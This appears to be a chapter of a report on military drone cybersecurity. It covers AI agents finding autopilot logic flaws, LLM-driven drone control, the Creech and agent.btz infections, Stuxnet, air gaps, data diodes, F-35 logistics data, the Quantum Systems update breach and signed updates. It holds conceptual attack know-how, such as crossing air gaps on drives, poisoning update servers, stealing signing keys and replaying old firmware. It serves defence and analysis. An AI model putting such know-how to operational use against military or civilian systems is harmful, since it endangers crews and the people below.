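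In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for logic flaws in both autopilots. Such a flaw makes a drone do the wrong thing without crashing its software, so ordinary testing tools often miss it. Their system first traces how each MAVLink command affects the rest of the code. One agent reads the traces and suggests possible flaws, a second writes and runs a simulated flight to provoke each one, and a third checks the flight log for the predicted behaviour.

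The first agent suggested 428 flaws. The system dropped 235 because checking them required hardware that the simulator lacked, such as a camera mount, and the log check eliminated another 46. Two human experts rejected 40 of the remaining 147 as false alarms and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 previously unknown flaws. There are probably more, since the log check missed 6 out of 25 in a separate test on flights with known flaws.

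More than half of the flaws, 57, involved commands with invalid or badly handled values. Another 29 arose when parts of the autopilot worked from inconsistent information. In one of these, a PX4 drone ordered to pause switched its displayed mode to "hold" but kept flying towards the next waypoint. The mode display would not have shown the operator that the order had failed. In another case, an operator added a no-fly zone across the route of a mission already loaded on the drone, and the drone flew through it.

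Most of these flaws would not give an outsider access, because the drone would still have to accept the attacker's message. But they could increase the harm done by an attacker whose messages the drone accepts, and they can cause accidents even without an attacker.

The models still needed help to find such flaws. In a preliminary test of one known flaw, GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces of code, but none of the four models tested found it when given the full source files. Liang and colleagues expect better models to handle longer and more complex code. They published their tools and the full list of flaws, which helps both maintainers and attackers.

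A public message format also makes it easier for AI to fly drones. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026), eleven language models flew the same missions on both autopilots. On PX4, the models' success rates over eight missions ranged from 57.5% to 100%, and seven of the eleven reached at least 92.5%. The system's safety checks sat between the language model and MAVLink, so they would not stop a program that sent MAVLink messages directly.

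### Getting repairs onto drones

Anyone can write a fix for open-source software, but it protects a drone only after the project's maintainers accept it, the manufacturer adds it to its own version and tests it, and someone installs it on each drone. There appear to be no public figures on how long this takes for military drones.

Message signing was slow to reach PX4. Developers submitted code to add it in 2021, according to Quad Lab's *MAVLINK 2 메시지 서명*, a Korean tutorial written while the proposal was still awaiting approval. PX4's documentation now describes signing as built in, but each operator still has to load a key and turn it on.

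Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so unpatched drones can become easier to attack. The risk is greatest for equipment that stays in service or storage for years. Small attack drones may be less exposed because units use them up within weeks, and the manufacturer can install the patched software on the next batch.

Outsiders often cannot check whether it has done so. PX4's licence lets a company keep its changes private, while ArduPilot's requires anyone who distributes a modified version to offer the source code to those who receive it. For a military drone, the recipient may be a single defence ministry, which has little reason to publish the code.

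## The Creech malware and the limits of air gaps

Armed forces keep many drone computers behind an air gap, with no connection to outside networks, so staff carry patches, maps and mission plans to them on portable drives. In 2011 malware spread on such drives at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predators and Reapers over Afghanistan and other countries.

### What happened at Creech

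Crews at Creech used portable hard drives to load map updates and move mission videos between computers. The military had restricted removable drives after the WikiLeaks disclosures, but Creech and a few other bases were exempt, according to eWeek's *U.S. Strategic Drone Fleet Infected by Stealthy Keylogger Malware* (2011), which summarised a report in Wired.

The Air Force says the malware on these drives was discovered on 15 September. Technicians at the base repeatedly removed it from the computers, but "it keeps coming back," one of Wired's sources said. They eventually erased computers completely and rebuilt them. An infected drive that nobody had cleaned would explain why the malware returned, because it would reinfect every clean computer it was connected to. Commanders told drone units at other bases to stop using removable drives.

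The crews kept flying throughout. Wired published its story on 7 October, and five days later the Air Force issued a statement, although it does not normally discuss the state of its forces.

### The two accounts

On 11 October, Noah Shachtman, who broke the story, reported in *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (2011) that the 24th Air Force, the unit that defended Air Force networks, had learned of the infection from his first article. Air Force Space Command's official statement, *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), contradicts him on this and several other points.

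| | Wired's sources | The Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Type of malware | A keylogger, which records what pilots type | A common credential stealer, which collects log-in details |
| Infected computers | Classified and unclassified machines, including those in drone "cockpits" | A stand-alone Windows network that supports missions |
| Discovery | Creech knew for two weeks, and the 24th Air Force read about it in the press | The 24th Air Force detected it and told Creech |
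| Removal | It kept coming back | Security tools detected it at once and stopped it spreading |
| Flights | Continued | Continued |

The descriptions of the malware as a keylogger and as a credential stealer overlap, because many credential stealers record keystrokes. An official quoted by the Associated Press described this malware as one of that kind, according to NPR's *AP: Drone Virus Could Have Come From Games Like 'Mafia Wars'* (2011). The important difference is how much it recorded. Pilots type messages to troops on the ground, as Shachtman explained in NPR's *Virus Infects Drone Network* (2011), so a full record of their keystrokes would reveal how missions work. A list of passwords would reveal less, but it could help someone log in later.

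The Air Force also said that the malware was not designed to transmit data. This is odd for a credential stealer, which is useful only if the thief receives the stolen passwords. Perhaps the Air Force meant only that the program did not copy files or video.

The malware's location matters more to the safety of the aircraft than its type. According to Hennigan's *Air Force says drone computer virus poses 'no threat'*, the infected systems ran backup power supplies, environmental controls and workstations. Malware confined to them might interrupt a mission, for example by cutting power, but it could not send an order to an aircraft. If it was on the pilots' own computers, as Wired's sources said, someone able to get it onto those machines might also have been able to install a more dangerous program. The official wording does not fully rule out an infection of the pilots' computers. It places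 the infected computers in the "ground control system", a term that would usually include the pilots' seats, but describes this system as separate from the one pilots use to fly.

By the Air Force's account, the 24th Air Force detected the malware itself. But that unit had its headquarters in Texas and could not have remotely monitored a computer with no network connection. If the unit did detect the malware, it probably did so when someone plugged an infected drive into a connected computer. The same drives would then have been moving between isolated and connected machines, which fits Wired's report better than it fits the picture of a single stand-alone network.

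Both accounts of who knew could be partly true. The 24th Air Force might have alerted Creech without the news reaching senior staff, and Shachtman's source said only that nobody had "highlighted" the infection to them. Rozenshtein (2011), in *Air Force Network Administrators Learned About the Drone Virus from Wired Magazine*, relays Wired's explanation that each base had its own technicians and nobody oversaw them all. The date is also uncertain. Route Fifty's *Drone virus may have originated with online gaming* (2011) puts the discovery on 24 September, close to the date Wired's sources gave.

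### How much control it gave

Charles Dodd, a security adviser quoted in Nextgov's *Air Force disputes drone virus reports*, called the malware a targeted virus and argued that anyone who records a pilot's keystrokes can control the drone. He gave no evidence that it was targeted, and recording keystrokes does not let an attacker send commands. For that, the attacker would need a program that produces commands the station's software accepts. To fly the aircraft in real time, they would also need a connection to that program.

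On the five-step scale, the Creech malware therefore reached "watching" at most, and only if someone received its recordings. Wired's sources did not believe any classified information had been lost. The infection was most likely an accident. An anonymous defence official said such programs usually steal passwords from people who gamble or play games online, and Shachtman also thought there was a good chance that nobody had aimed it at the base. But Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Nextgov that even an accidental infection can give other intruders a way in.

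General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, said the virus had come in "from the wild", probably when someone changed a hard drive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*. Investigators were still trying to establish how it got in. eWeek's *Air Force Claims Drone Malware Was 'Nuisance' Rather Than Serious Threat* (2011) pointed out that the official statement did not mention the reported reinfections or say whether the clean-up was complete. The statement also did not name the malware or give the number of infected computers. The Air Force appears never to have published the investigation's findings.

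### The 2008 infection of US military networks

Three years earlier, a thumb drive had caused a much larger infection. Someone plugged the infected drive into a military laptop in the Middle East, and the malware spread through US Central Command's classified and unclassified systems, according to *Remarks on Cyber at the Council on Foreign Relations* (Lynn, 2010). William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, called it the worst cyberattack in the Pentagon's history. The Center for Homeland Defense and Security's *2008 Cyberattack on United States DoD* reports that someone had been using the drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

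The malware, agent.btz, spread from removable drives to computers and then to other drives. It was not sophisticated. A security company had rated its family as a very low risk, and turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly inserted drive would have stopped it spreading that way. Even so, Shachtman (2010) reported in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that the clean-up took almost 14 months. The Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The general in charge asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

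Lynn said that the malware could have sent data to foreign servers, but he did not say that it had. The isolation of the classified networks failed to keep the malware out, but it probably limited what anyone could do with it. The networks had very few connections to the internet, so the malware had little chance to send anything out or receive instructions. Officers who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman that they did not know whether any information had left the networks, and some doubted Lynn's claim that a foreign intelligence service was responsible.

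### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, was built to work without a connection to its makers. It altered the industrial controllers that run machinery, and is now widely understood to have targeted the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The security company Symantec analyzed it in the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

Engineers usually program such controllers from Windows computers that are not connected to the internet. Symantec speculated from the worm's features that an insider or contractor brought Stuxnet into the plant, perhaps on a removable drive. The worm would then have spread through the local network, and another removable drive would have carried it to a computer used to program the controllers. Its makers expected that computer to have no internet connection, so they built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm. When Stuxnet found the right Siemens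 software and equipment, it changed the controllers' code and hid the changes from the engineers.

This took a lot of preparation because every plant configures its controllers differently. The attackers needed the target's design documents and would have had to build a copy of its equipment to test the worm. Symantec estimated that the work may have taken five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers. An attacker who wanted to sabotage an isolated drone ground station in this way would also need to know its software and equipment in detail, and could not correct a mistake once the code was inside.

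Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target. By late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Malware that spreads widely is more likely to reach an isolated machine, but also more likely to be discovered.

### What an air gap prevents and what it delays

An air gap prevents live remote control, because an intruder who relies on a portable drive has to wait for someone to carry it. If staff move a drive across the gap once a day, sending an order and getting a reply can take two days, by which time the flight is over. Stealing data is also slow, and someone may notice, because every file has to leave on a drive.

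Attackers can program malware to act without further contact when it detects a certain date, program or type of equipment. An air gap forces them to plan everything in advance and delays the malware until someone brings in an infected drive, but it does not stop the malware from acting once inside. On a drone base, the obvious danger is to work done before take-off, such as preparing routes, because malware can alter a route on the ground without contacting the attacker again.

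The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps. All of them used USB drives. About half could only send information out, so the attackers could not send them new commands. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as to copy certain kinds of file. All 17 were built for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

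These figures may understate the problem, because isolated computers do not send reports to security companies and several of the 17 were active for years before anyone exposed them. The technique is still in use. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered in December 2025, in which a North Korean group used removable drives to pass commands and information to and from isolated computers.

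Researchers have shown that malware can also send data across an air gap without a drive, such as by making a computer emit faint radio signals, sound or flashes of light. ESET found no confirmed attack that used such a method. Most of these methods work only once malware is running on the isolated computer, so an attacker still needs another way to get it there. Objects other than drives can also bring malware in, and captured drones have carried it.

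### One-way devices, scanning and transfer rules

A data diode is a device that lets data travel in only one direction. A common type has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. Because the receiving end has no light source, malware there cannot send anything back through the fibre.

The receiver also cannot report a missing file, so the sender has to allow for losses, for example by sending every file several times. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being lost, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing the file to one in a million.

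A data diode lets data through in only one direction, but it does not inspect that data. A diode pointing into the secure network lets maps in and stops secrets from leaking out, but malware can enter with the maps. One pointing outwards lets video out and blocks anything coming in, but spyware already inside can send out documents with the video. Drone crews have to move data both ways, and an attacker who can pass data through a pair of diodes pointing in opposite directions has a two-way channel again.

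The direction and the content of a transfer therefore need separate checks. *Shedding Light on Cross Domain Solutions* assigns the content check to a content inspector, which examines data against approved rules. Simple data is easiest to inspect. A program can check every field of a short, fixed-length message, such as a set of coordinates, but a video or an office document has far more places to hide something. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) lists diodes alongside content filters, malware scanners and isolated test computers that open a suspicious file to see what it does. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also warns against relying on a single device between two networks.

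Scanning works best against known malware. It found the common program at Creech, but it could easily miss one written for a single target. Opening files on a test computer helps, though some malware stays inactive unless it detects its target. A test computer without the Siemens software and equipment might have revealed Stuxnet copying itself, but not its sabotage.

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives transfer rules for isolated networks that control physical equipment. It recommends using only drives that the organisation owns, restricting them to named people and purposes, scanning them before and after use, and reformatting them before they move to different equipment. It also recommends that computers run only approved files and that drives be write-protected when staff only need to read from them.

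Write protection would have broken the cycle by which agent.btz spread, because an infected computer cannot copy malware onto a drive it cannot change. It does not protect against malware already on the drive. NIST also recommends comparing checksums to detect changes made to a file in transit, but this will not reveal malware that was in the file when the sender calculated the checksum, as with an infected vendor update.

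All these rules take time to follow. If checking and reformatting a drive takes 20 minutes and a base moves 30 drives a day, the work takes ten hours a day. Creech had an exemption because its crews depended on the drives, and a base under pressure to keep aircraft flying has good reason to ask for another.

### How isolated drone operations are today

A station that flies a drone by satellite does not have a strict air gap, because it needs network connections to reach the aircraft. Encryption and controlled gateways can keep this network apart from the public internet, but unlike physical separation, they rely on software and settings that can fail. Reaper crews in the United States now also handle take-off and landing, which makes operations more dependent on such connections. Support computers, such as those on the network that the Air Force said was infected in 2011, are more likely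 to be strictly isolated.

Cloud services can also be cut off from the internet. In December 2022 the Pentagon signed contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud computing at every classification level. An air gap around a cloud encloses a large shared system instead of a single computer, so malware that gets inside may be able to reach many more machines. Protection then depends on internal barriers between users and programs.

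Those barriers can be weak in new systems. In September 2025 an internal US Army memo rated an early version of a battlefield network, built by a team led by the defence company Anduril, as very high risk. It warned that the Army could not control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version.

Ukraine has largely chosen to connect its drone units rather than isolate them. They share video and targets through Vezha and DELTA, and DELTA runs in the cloud. In 2023 the government approved keeping DELTA's cloud components abroad, out of reach of Russian missiles. These connections help units find and hit targets within minutes, but they also expose users to ordinary internet attacks. In December 2022 attackers used a defence ministry employee's e-mail account to send DELTA users a fake security update containing malware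 that stole files and passwords.

Small drones are often even less isolated, because their crews fly them from laptops and tablets that may download maps and software over the internet. The basic Shahed-136 is almost completely isolated, since nobody can reach it over a network in flight, but it still depends on the equipment that loads its route.

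## Maintenance equipment, mission data and software updates

Every drone takes in data before it flies. The data comes from computers that belong to squadrons, contractors and manufacturers, and the aircraft has to rely on most of it. In autumn 2026, attackers placed a malicious file on an update server of the German drone maker Quantum Systems, and the German military stopped flying the company's drones as a precaution.

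### What goes into an aircraft between flights

The names and equipment vary, but large drones and crewed combat aircraft need much the same data.

| Data | Which computer supplies it | What false content could change |
|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware | The manufacturer's computers, usually through a maintenance laptop | How the aircraft carries out any order |
| Settings and calibration data | A maintenance laptop | How the software interprets its sensors and engines |
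| Maps and terrain heights | A mapping agency's computers, through the mission-planning computer | Where the aircraft expects hills, borders and landmarks |
| Routes and lost-link plans | The mission-planning computer | Where the aircraft goes, above all when nobody can correct it |
| Threat library | A specialised military laboratory | Which radars the aircraft recognises, and as whose |
| Cryptographic keys | A key-management computer, through a handheld loader | Who can read the link and give orders |
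| Diagnostic data, which leaves the aircraft | The aircraft's own recorders | Which faults technicians repair, and whether they let the aircraft fly |

The smaller files can be just as dangerous as software, even though software affects the most functions. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M transport aircraft crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of the six people on board. During installation of the engine software, someone had accidentally wiped the data that the engine computers needed to interpret torque, the turning force on the propellers. Three of the four engines stopped responding properly after take-off.

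Maps can also be wrong without any attack. In January 2013 the American minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef in the Philippines that its digital chart showed about eight nautical miles (15 km) from its true position. The Navy also blamed the ship's officers, who had not checked the chart against other evidence. A drone that relies on stored terrain heights to clear a ridge has no one on board to watch for it, so it needs another check, such as a radar that measures its height above the ground.

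An altered lost-link plan could go unnoticed for a long time because the aircraft uses it only after losing contact, when the crew can no longer correct it. The hourly checks by Reaper crews help only if their screens show the plan stored on the aircraft rather than a copy on the ground.

A mismatched key only keeps the aircraft on the ground. A key that an enemy also knows is worse because the link works normally and nobody has a reason to replace it.

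False diagnostic data could lead technicians to ground a healthy aircraft or clear a faulty one. Attackers can also steal maintenance documents. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found a hacker trying to sell Reaper maintenance course books for about $150 to $200. He had taken them from the computer of a captain at Creech Air Force Base, through a home or office router that still had its factory password. The documents were not classified and gave him no access to an aircraft, but they could have helped a more capable attacker understand how the equipment works.

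### The F-15 test

Few public tests have examined the equipment that moves data on and off military aircraft. In August 2019 the U.S. Air Force let seven vetted hackers examine one such component of the F-15, a crewed fighter. The security company Synack brought the team to Las Vegas during DEF CON, a hacker conference, and Joseph Marks described the test in The Washington Post.

The component was the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, a metal box costing about $20,000 that collects data from the jet's cameras and sensors in flight. Over two days, the hackers loaded malware onto it and took it apart with pliers and screwdrivers. They found several serious flaws, some of which could have let an attacker shut the station down completely.

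The same team had found some of these flaws the previous November, when it tested the system without physical access, and the Air Force had tried to repair what it found. Will Roper, then head of Air Force acquisition, said the hackers got back in through weaknesses they already knew about. He blamed the service for putting cost, schedule and efficiency ahead of security for decades.

On the five-step scale, shutting down the station counts as disrupting, and the Air Force would lose recorded data rather than an aircraft. The hackers did not steer an F-15 or reach its flight controls. The station was on a table, disconnected from the jet's other computers, so they could not test whether malware would spread from it to those computers. To find out, Roper next wanted to let hackers search a whole aircraft for ways to move from one system to another.

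The hackers could also open the box undisturbed, whereas a real attacker would need an insider, a stolen unit or access to a workshop. But hundreds of people handle an aircraft and its spare parts over its lifetime, and a box that collects data on every flight regularly exchanges files with computers on the ground.

### The F-35's logistics and mission data

In the F-35's support system, these computers form a network. The F-35 is also a crewed fighter. Its original logistics system, ALIS (the Autonomic Logistics Information System), tracks parts, faults and repairs and supports mission planning. Technicians connect portable computers to the aircraft and exchange data with a squadron server. The server communicates through a national gateway with central computers that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, runs in Texas.

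*F-35 Sustainment* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that data from the whole American F-35 fleet passed through one gateway and one central unit, neither of which had a backup. If either failed, the entire fleet could go offline.

The F-35 programme office said that the jets could operate for up to 30 days without a connection to ALIS. The Pentagon's test office recommended trying longer periods without it because of threats to networks and bases. It also reported in 2018 that some vulnerabilities found in earlier cybersecurity tests had not been fixed.

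In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), GAO reported that electronic records for parts were often missing or wrong because of ordinary errors, so ALIS could mark an airworthy jet as unfit to fly. Squadron leaders sometimes decided to fly these jets anyway. One Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds.

An attacker who altered the records could therefore keep jets on the ground without touching their software. Squadron leaders can limit this kind of attack by overruling records they know to be wrong, but people who see false warnings every week may also overrule a true one. The Pentagon decided in 2020 to replace ALIS with a new system, ODIN, partly to solve these problems, and has been moving squadrons over in stages.

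Mission data files, a separate product, describe the radars and other signals that an F-35 may meet in a given region. A laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida compiles them. The files determine which signals the jet's sensors search for and how they identify them. If the entry for a missile battery's radar is missing or wrong, the jet may warn its pilot late or not at all. If the files identify a friendly radar as hostile, the pilot may have to resolve the contradiction within seconds.

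The test office repeatedly criticised the laboratory's equipment. The tools were so cumbersome that creating and checking a new set of files took months, and the laboratory had too few signal generators to reproduce a dense enemy air defence. Equipment that made it hard for the laboratory to find its own mistakes would also make it hard to detect a small, deliberate change to the files.

Most foreign buyers of the F-35 depend on the United States for mission data files and software. In March 2025, when some European politicians worried that Washington could disable their jets, the programme office denied that the F-35 had a "kill switch". Withholding updates and spare parts would take effect more slowly than a kill switch. The jets could still fly, but their threat data would become outdated and parts would run out.

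GAO and the test office found failures, delays and unrepaired weaknesses, but they did not report that an enemy had used ALIS or mission data to control a jet.

### The Quantum Systems breach

In 2026 attackers broke into Quantum Systems, a maker of small drones founded in 2015 and based in Bavaria. Public information about the breach comes from a company statement and press reports. Quantum Systems makes the Vector, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, call Falke. Operators use the company's QBase software on the ground to plan missions, supervise flights and process the results.

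On 12 November Quantum Systems announced that it had discovered a cyberattack by "hostile actors" in late October. It said it had contained the threat, that its drones were safe to use and that it was investigating with the authorities and outside experts (B.T., *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør*, 2026). The company did not disclose how the attackers got in or what the malware could do (Antipov, *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю*, 2026).

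Der Spiegel reported that unknown attackers had installed malware on an internal update server and that the Bundeswehr had temporarily grounded all its drones from the company in October, according to Federalna's *Cyber napad na njemačkog proizvođača dronova* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the attackers sent out a malicious file disguised as an update, using a server that delivers new versions of the ground-control and mission-planning software, according to Li's summary in *德国无人机制造商遭网络攻击* (2026).

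Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), citing both publications, reports that the file reached servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, where a check detected it. Antipov adds that the update aroused suspicion because it had been sent out in an unusual way. Nobody has said publicly how many customers installed it, or whether the attackers gained lasting access to any customer's network.

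No infection of an aircraft has been confirmed. Belkin (2026), in *Хакеры атаковали немецкую компанию, поставляющую дроны Украине*, a report for Russian state television, says, citing Der Spiegel, that the file did not reach the drones. That may well be right, but investigators have not published the evidence needed to rule out an infection.

It is also slightly unclear when the grounding ended. The Financial Times reported on 12 November that the Bundeswehr had suspended use of the drones, while the company said the same day that its fleet was operational. On 13 November the company told Reuters that the German drones were flying again and that no other customer had stopped using its products. The interruption lasted at most about three weeks, if the Bundeswehr acted soon after the discovery. According to the Financial Times, it kept the company out of a recent military exercise.

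The known result ranks as "disrupting" on the five-step scale, and the disruption came from the Bundeswehr's own decision to ground the drones. That decision was reasonable because QBase handles missions before and during flight. Malware in QBase could in principle copy reconnaissance results, change a route or send commands, but nobody has shown that this file could do any of those things. The company has not released a technical description that would let outsiders judge.

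The attacker remains unknown. Federalna reported that Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence service and information-security agency had joined the investigation. A prosecutor general is also investigating, according to *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum*. German intelligence had earlier warned that Russia might target defence companies that support Ukraine. Quantum Systems, which has more than 200 employees in Ukraine, fits that description, but this does not establish that Russia was responsible.

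According to *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026), Ukraine also receives the same QBase updates. Quantum Systems has military contracts in Spain and the Netherlands, and a version of QBase works with its civilian survey drones. No infected ground stations have been reported among these users. The company says no other customer stopped flying, but it declined to discuss individual customers, and outsiders have no other source for the claim.

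### How a signed update works

A signed update carries proof of who issued it, so a customer does not have to trust the server that delivers it. The manufacturer first runs the finished software *m* through a public function *H*, such as SHA-256, to produce a short fingerprint. It then signs the fingerprint with its private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(m))

The device that receives the file *m′* calculates a new fingerprint and installs the file only if the signature matches:

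Verify(public key, H(m′), s) = true

Any change to the file makes the signature check fail, as with the authentication tags on commands, and only someone with the private key can make a new valid signature. An intruder who controls only the update server can therefore withhold or corrupt the software, but cannot make the device install malware.

Quantum Systems has not said whether QBase checks signatures. If it does, and the attackers controlled the server but not the signing key, customers' computers could have downloaded the malicious file but not installed it. This would fit the reports that the file reached servers without a confirmed infection. The reports would fit equally well if the file was unsigned and administrators noticed it in time.

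Devices also need to check their software each time they start, because someone with physical access could replace it after installation. The public key used for this check has to be stored where an attacker cannot overwrite it, such as in a read-only part of a chip. Otherwise the attacker could install their own key, and the device would accept any software they signed.

Maps, routes and threat libraries need digital signatures just as programs do, but many systems protect only the programs this way. Because routes change daily, the squadron has to sign them instead of the manufacturer. The squadron's signing key is therefore kept on or near the mission-planning computer, where it is much harder to guard than a key that a company uses once a month.

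### Protecting the signing key

Signatures don't protect against an attacker who has stolen the private key. Stuxnet's makers signed some of its components with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows accepted those components as legitimate. Manufacturers can keep their keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs files but never releases the key. However, someone who can submit a file to the module may still get a valid signature.

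Requiring several people to sign reduces this risk. Suppose three employees hold separate keys, and each key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year. If one key is enough to approve an update, the attacker has a 14% chance of obtaining one. If the device requires two of the three, the chance drops to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent. If all three employees approve updates on computers in the same infected office network, the extra signatures add little protection.

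Customers also need a way to cancel a stolen key. A drone in storage cannot download the list of cancelled keys as a connected computer can, so someone has to load the list onto it before it accepts another update.

### When the manufacturer signs the malware

A valid signature shows where software came from but does not show that it is safe. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds discovered that intruders had broken into the computers that built its network-management software and inserted a backdoor before the signing step. The company therefore signed the backdoor along with its own code. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the compromised software, and the intruders then exploited the backdoor against a much smaller number of them, including nine US federal agencies.

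A second team can check for this failure by compiling the same source code on separate computers and comparing the two results bit by bit. A difference suggests that something interfered with one of the builds. The comparison works only if the build process is reproducible, meaning that the same code always produces the same file. It does not detect changes an attacker has made to the source code itself, so someone also has to review source code changes and test how the software behaves.

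Armed forces can test an update on their own equipment before they accept it. They often don't have the source code, but they can watch what the new version does, for example whether planning software opens network connections it did not need before. Malware that stays inactive until it reaches its target, as Stuxnet did, may still pass such a test.

### Staged release and rollback

Staged release means installing an update on a few machines first and on the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose that a new version causes one flight in 50 to fail, and that a unit tries it on ten drones, which make ten flights each. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

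1 − (49/50)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

and at most ten drones are exposed during the trial, instead of the whole fleet. Staging works against accidents and noisy attacks. It does little against malware that stays quiet until everyone has installed it.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to customers around the world, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart and needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike had been releasing its programs in stages but not these data files, and afterwards it began releasing both in stages. A drone fleet's maps and threat libraries also need staged release.

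Rollback means returning to an earlier software version that worked. Many devices keep two copies, install the new version over the older copy and switch back automatically if the device fails to start. This repairs a broken update, but it does not undo everything that malware may have done in the meantime, such as stealing passwords or altering saved routes. A maintenance crew may also have to erase the computer and reload its keys and mission data.

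Attackers can also exploit rollback. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker can present it to a device as an update. Devices guard against this by refusing any version number lower than the highest they have accepted. If the manufacturer needs to withdraw a bad version, it can reissue the earlier code with a higher version number and a new signature.

These measures all slow updates, which matters in a war where an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. Fixing a flaw that an enemy is already using may justify skipping most of the trial, but a cosmetic change such as a new map colour does not, even though both updates may arrive through the same server.

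### Why one supplier can affect a whole fleet

A radio attack affects only aircraft within range of the transmitter. If an army has 1,000 drones spread evenly along a 1,000 km front, an enemy transmitter on the front line with a range of 30 km covers about 60 km of the front, and so about 60 drones. The enemy needs more transmitters to reach the others, and each becomes a target once it starts transmitting.

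By contrast, if all 1,000 drones or their ground stations take software from the same supplier, one malicious update can reach them all regardless of distance, including those in storage or on another continent. The attacker can also set it to activate everywhere at a chosen time. The breach of servers for Russia's "1001" drone firmware, covered in a later section, involved the same kind of dependence.

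On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers entered the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's military used. They sent commands that overwrote memory in tens of thousands of modems across Europe. Many of the modems had to be replaced, although the attackers had not destroyed any satellites or jammed any signals. Thousands of wind turbines in Germany also lost their remote monitoring. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

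Attacks on signals can also have wide effects. Spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad reportedly have a range of 450 km, and interference with one satellite can affect everyone who uses it. An attack through a supplier, meanwhile, reaches only customers who install the update. Armed forces rarely update every aircraft on the same day, and an air gap delays delivery. Units that fly several types of drone with different software would lose only some of them.

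Systems that run identical software can all fail at once, even without an attacker. In February 2007 a group of American F-22 fighters flying from Hawaii to Japan lost navigation and other systems when they crossed the International Date Line. A programming error affected all the jets in the same way, and spare computers running the same code would not have helped. None of the jets could guide the others, so they followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

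An attacker may be able to pose as a supplier instead of breaking into one. The hacker group GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026 to get into Ukrainian defence and procurement networks, according to 24 Kanal's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026). If a buyer accepts a fraudulent company as a supplier, signature checks cannot detect the fraud, because the company's updates would carry valid signatures. Signature checks also cannot detect a backdoor in the hardware that performs them.

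## Foreign components and the DJI bans

An army that buys a drone has to trust its manufacturer and the makers of its parts. The largest manufacturer, DJI of Shenzhen, China, has about 90% of the world's consumer drone market, according to testimony to a congressional commission that Judge Garcia (2026) quoted in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. American soldiers used DJI drones widely until the US Army ordered them to stop in 2017, and the United States has tightened its restrictions several times since. No public evidence shows that DJI has given its drones a hidden feature for seizing control of them, but the American case for the bans does not depend on finding one.

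### Four different worries

Critics of Chinese drones may have any of four concerns. The drone or its app may send pictures and flight records to the manufacturer, and a government could then obtain them. The software may contain an accidental flaw that any attacker can use. The manufacturer may have installed a backdoor. It may also stop delivering parts and updates, which can halt production or ground a fleet without giving anyone control of a drone.

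These worries need different remedies. Keeping a drone off the internet can stop it sending data to its manufacturer but does nothing about a battery shortage. A patch repairs an accidental flaw, but a buyer who suspects the manufacturer has little reason to trust its patches. A domestic supplier may be more dependable in a crisis but still write poor software.

The danger also depends on the part.

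| Part | What a malicious version could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flight controller, the autopilot's computer | Steer or crash the drone, or ignore its crew | Needs a receiver to get new orders in flight |
| Radio | Cut the link, give away the drone's position or pass on hidden orders | Cannot read or forge orders that a separate unit has encrypted and authenticated |
| Camera | Store or alter pictures, or attack other parts through a shared data connection | Does not control the motors |
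| Motor controller | Stop a motor, which usually crashes a quadcopter | Does not normally know where the drone is |
| Battery with its own chip | Report a false charge or cut the power | Can end a flight but not choose its destination |
| Simple motor | Fail early | Contains no software |

To hijack a drone in flight, an attacker needs a way to send it orders and a way to influence the autopilot. A foreign radio and a foreign flight controller together could provide both. An army can reduce the risk by placing its own encryption unit between them, so the radio handles only data it can neither read nor forge. This does not stop a malicious flight controller from acting on its own at a preset time or place.

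Parts can also do harm without software. In September 2024 Israel detonated explosives hidden in the batteries of thousands of pagers that it had supplied to Hezbollah through front companies.

### The Army's order and the laws that followed

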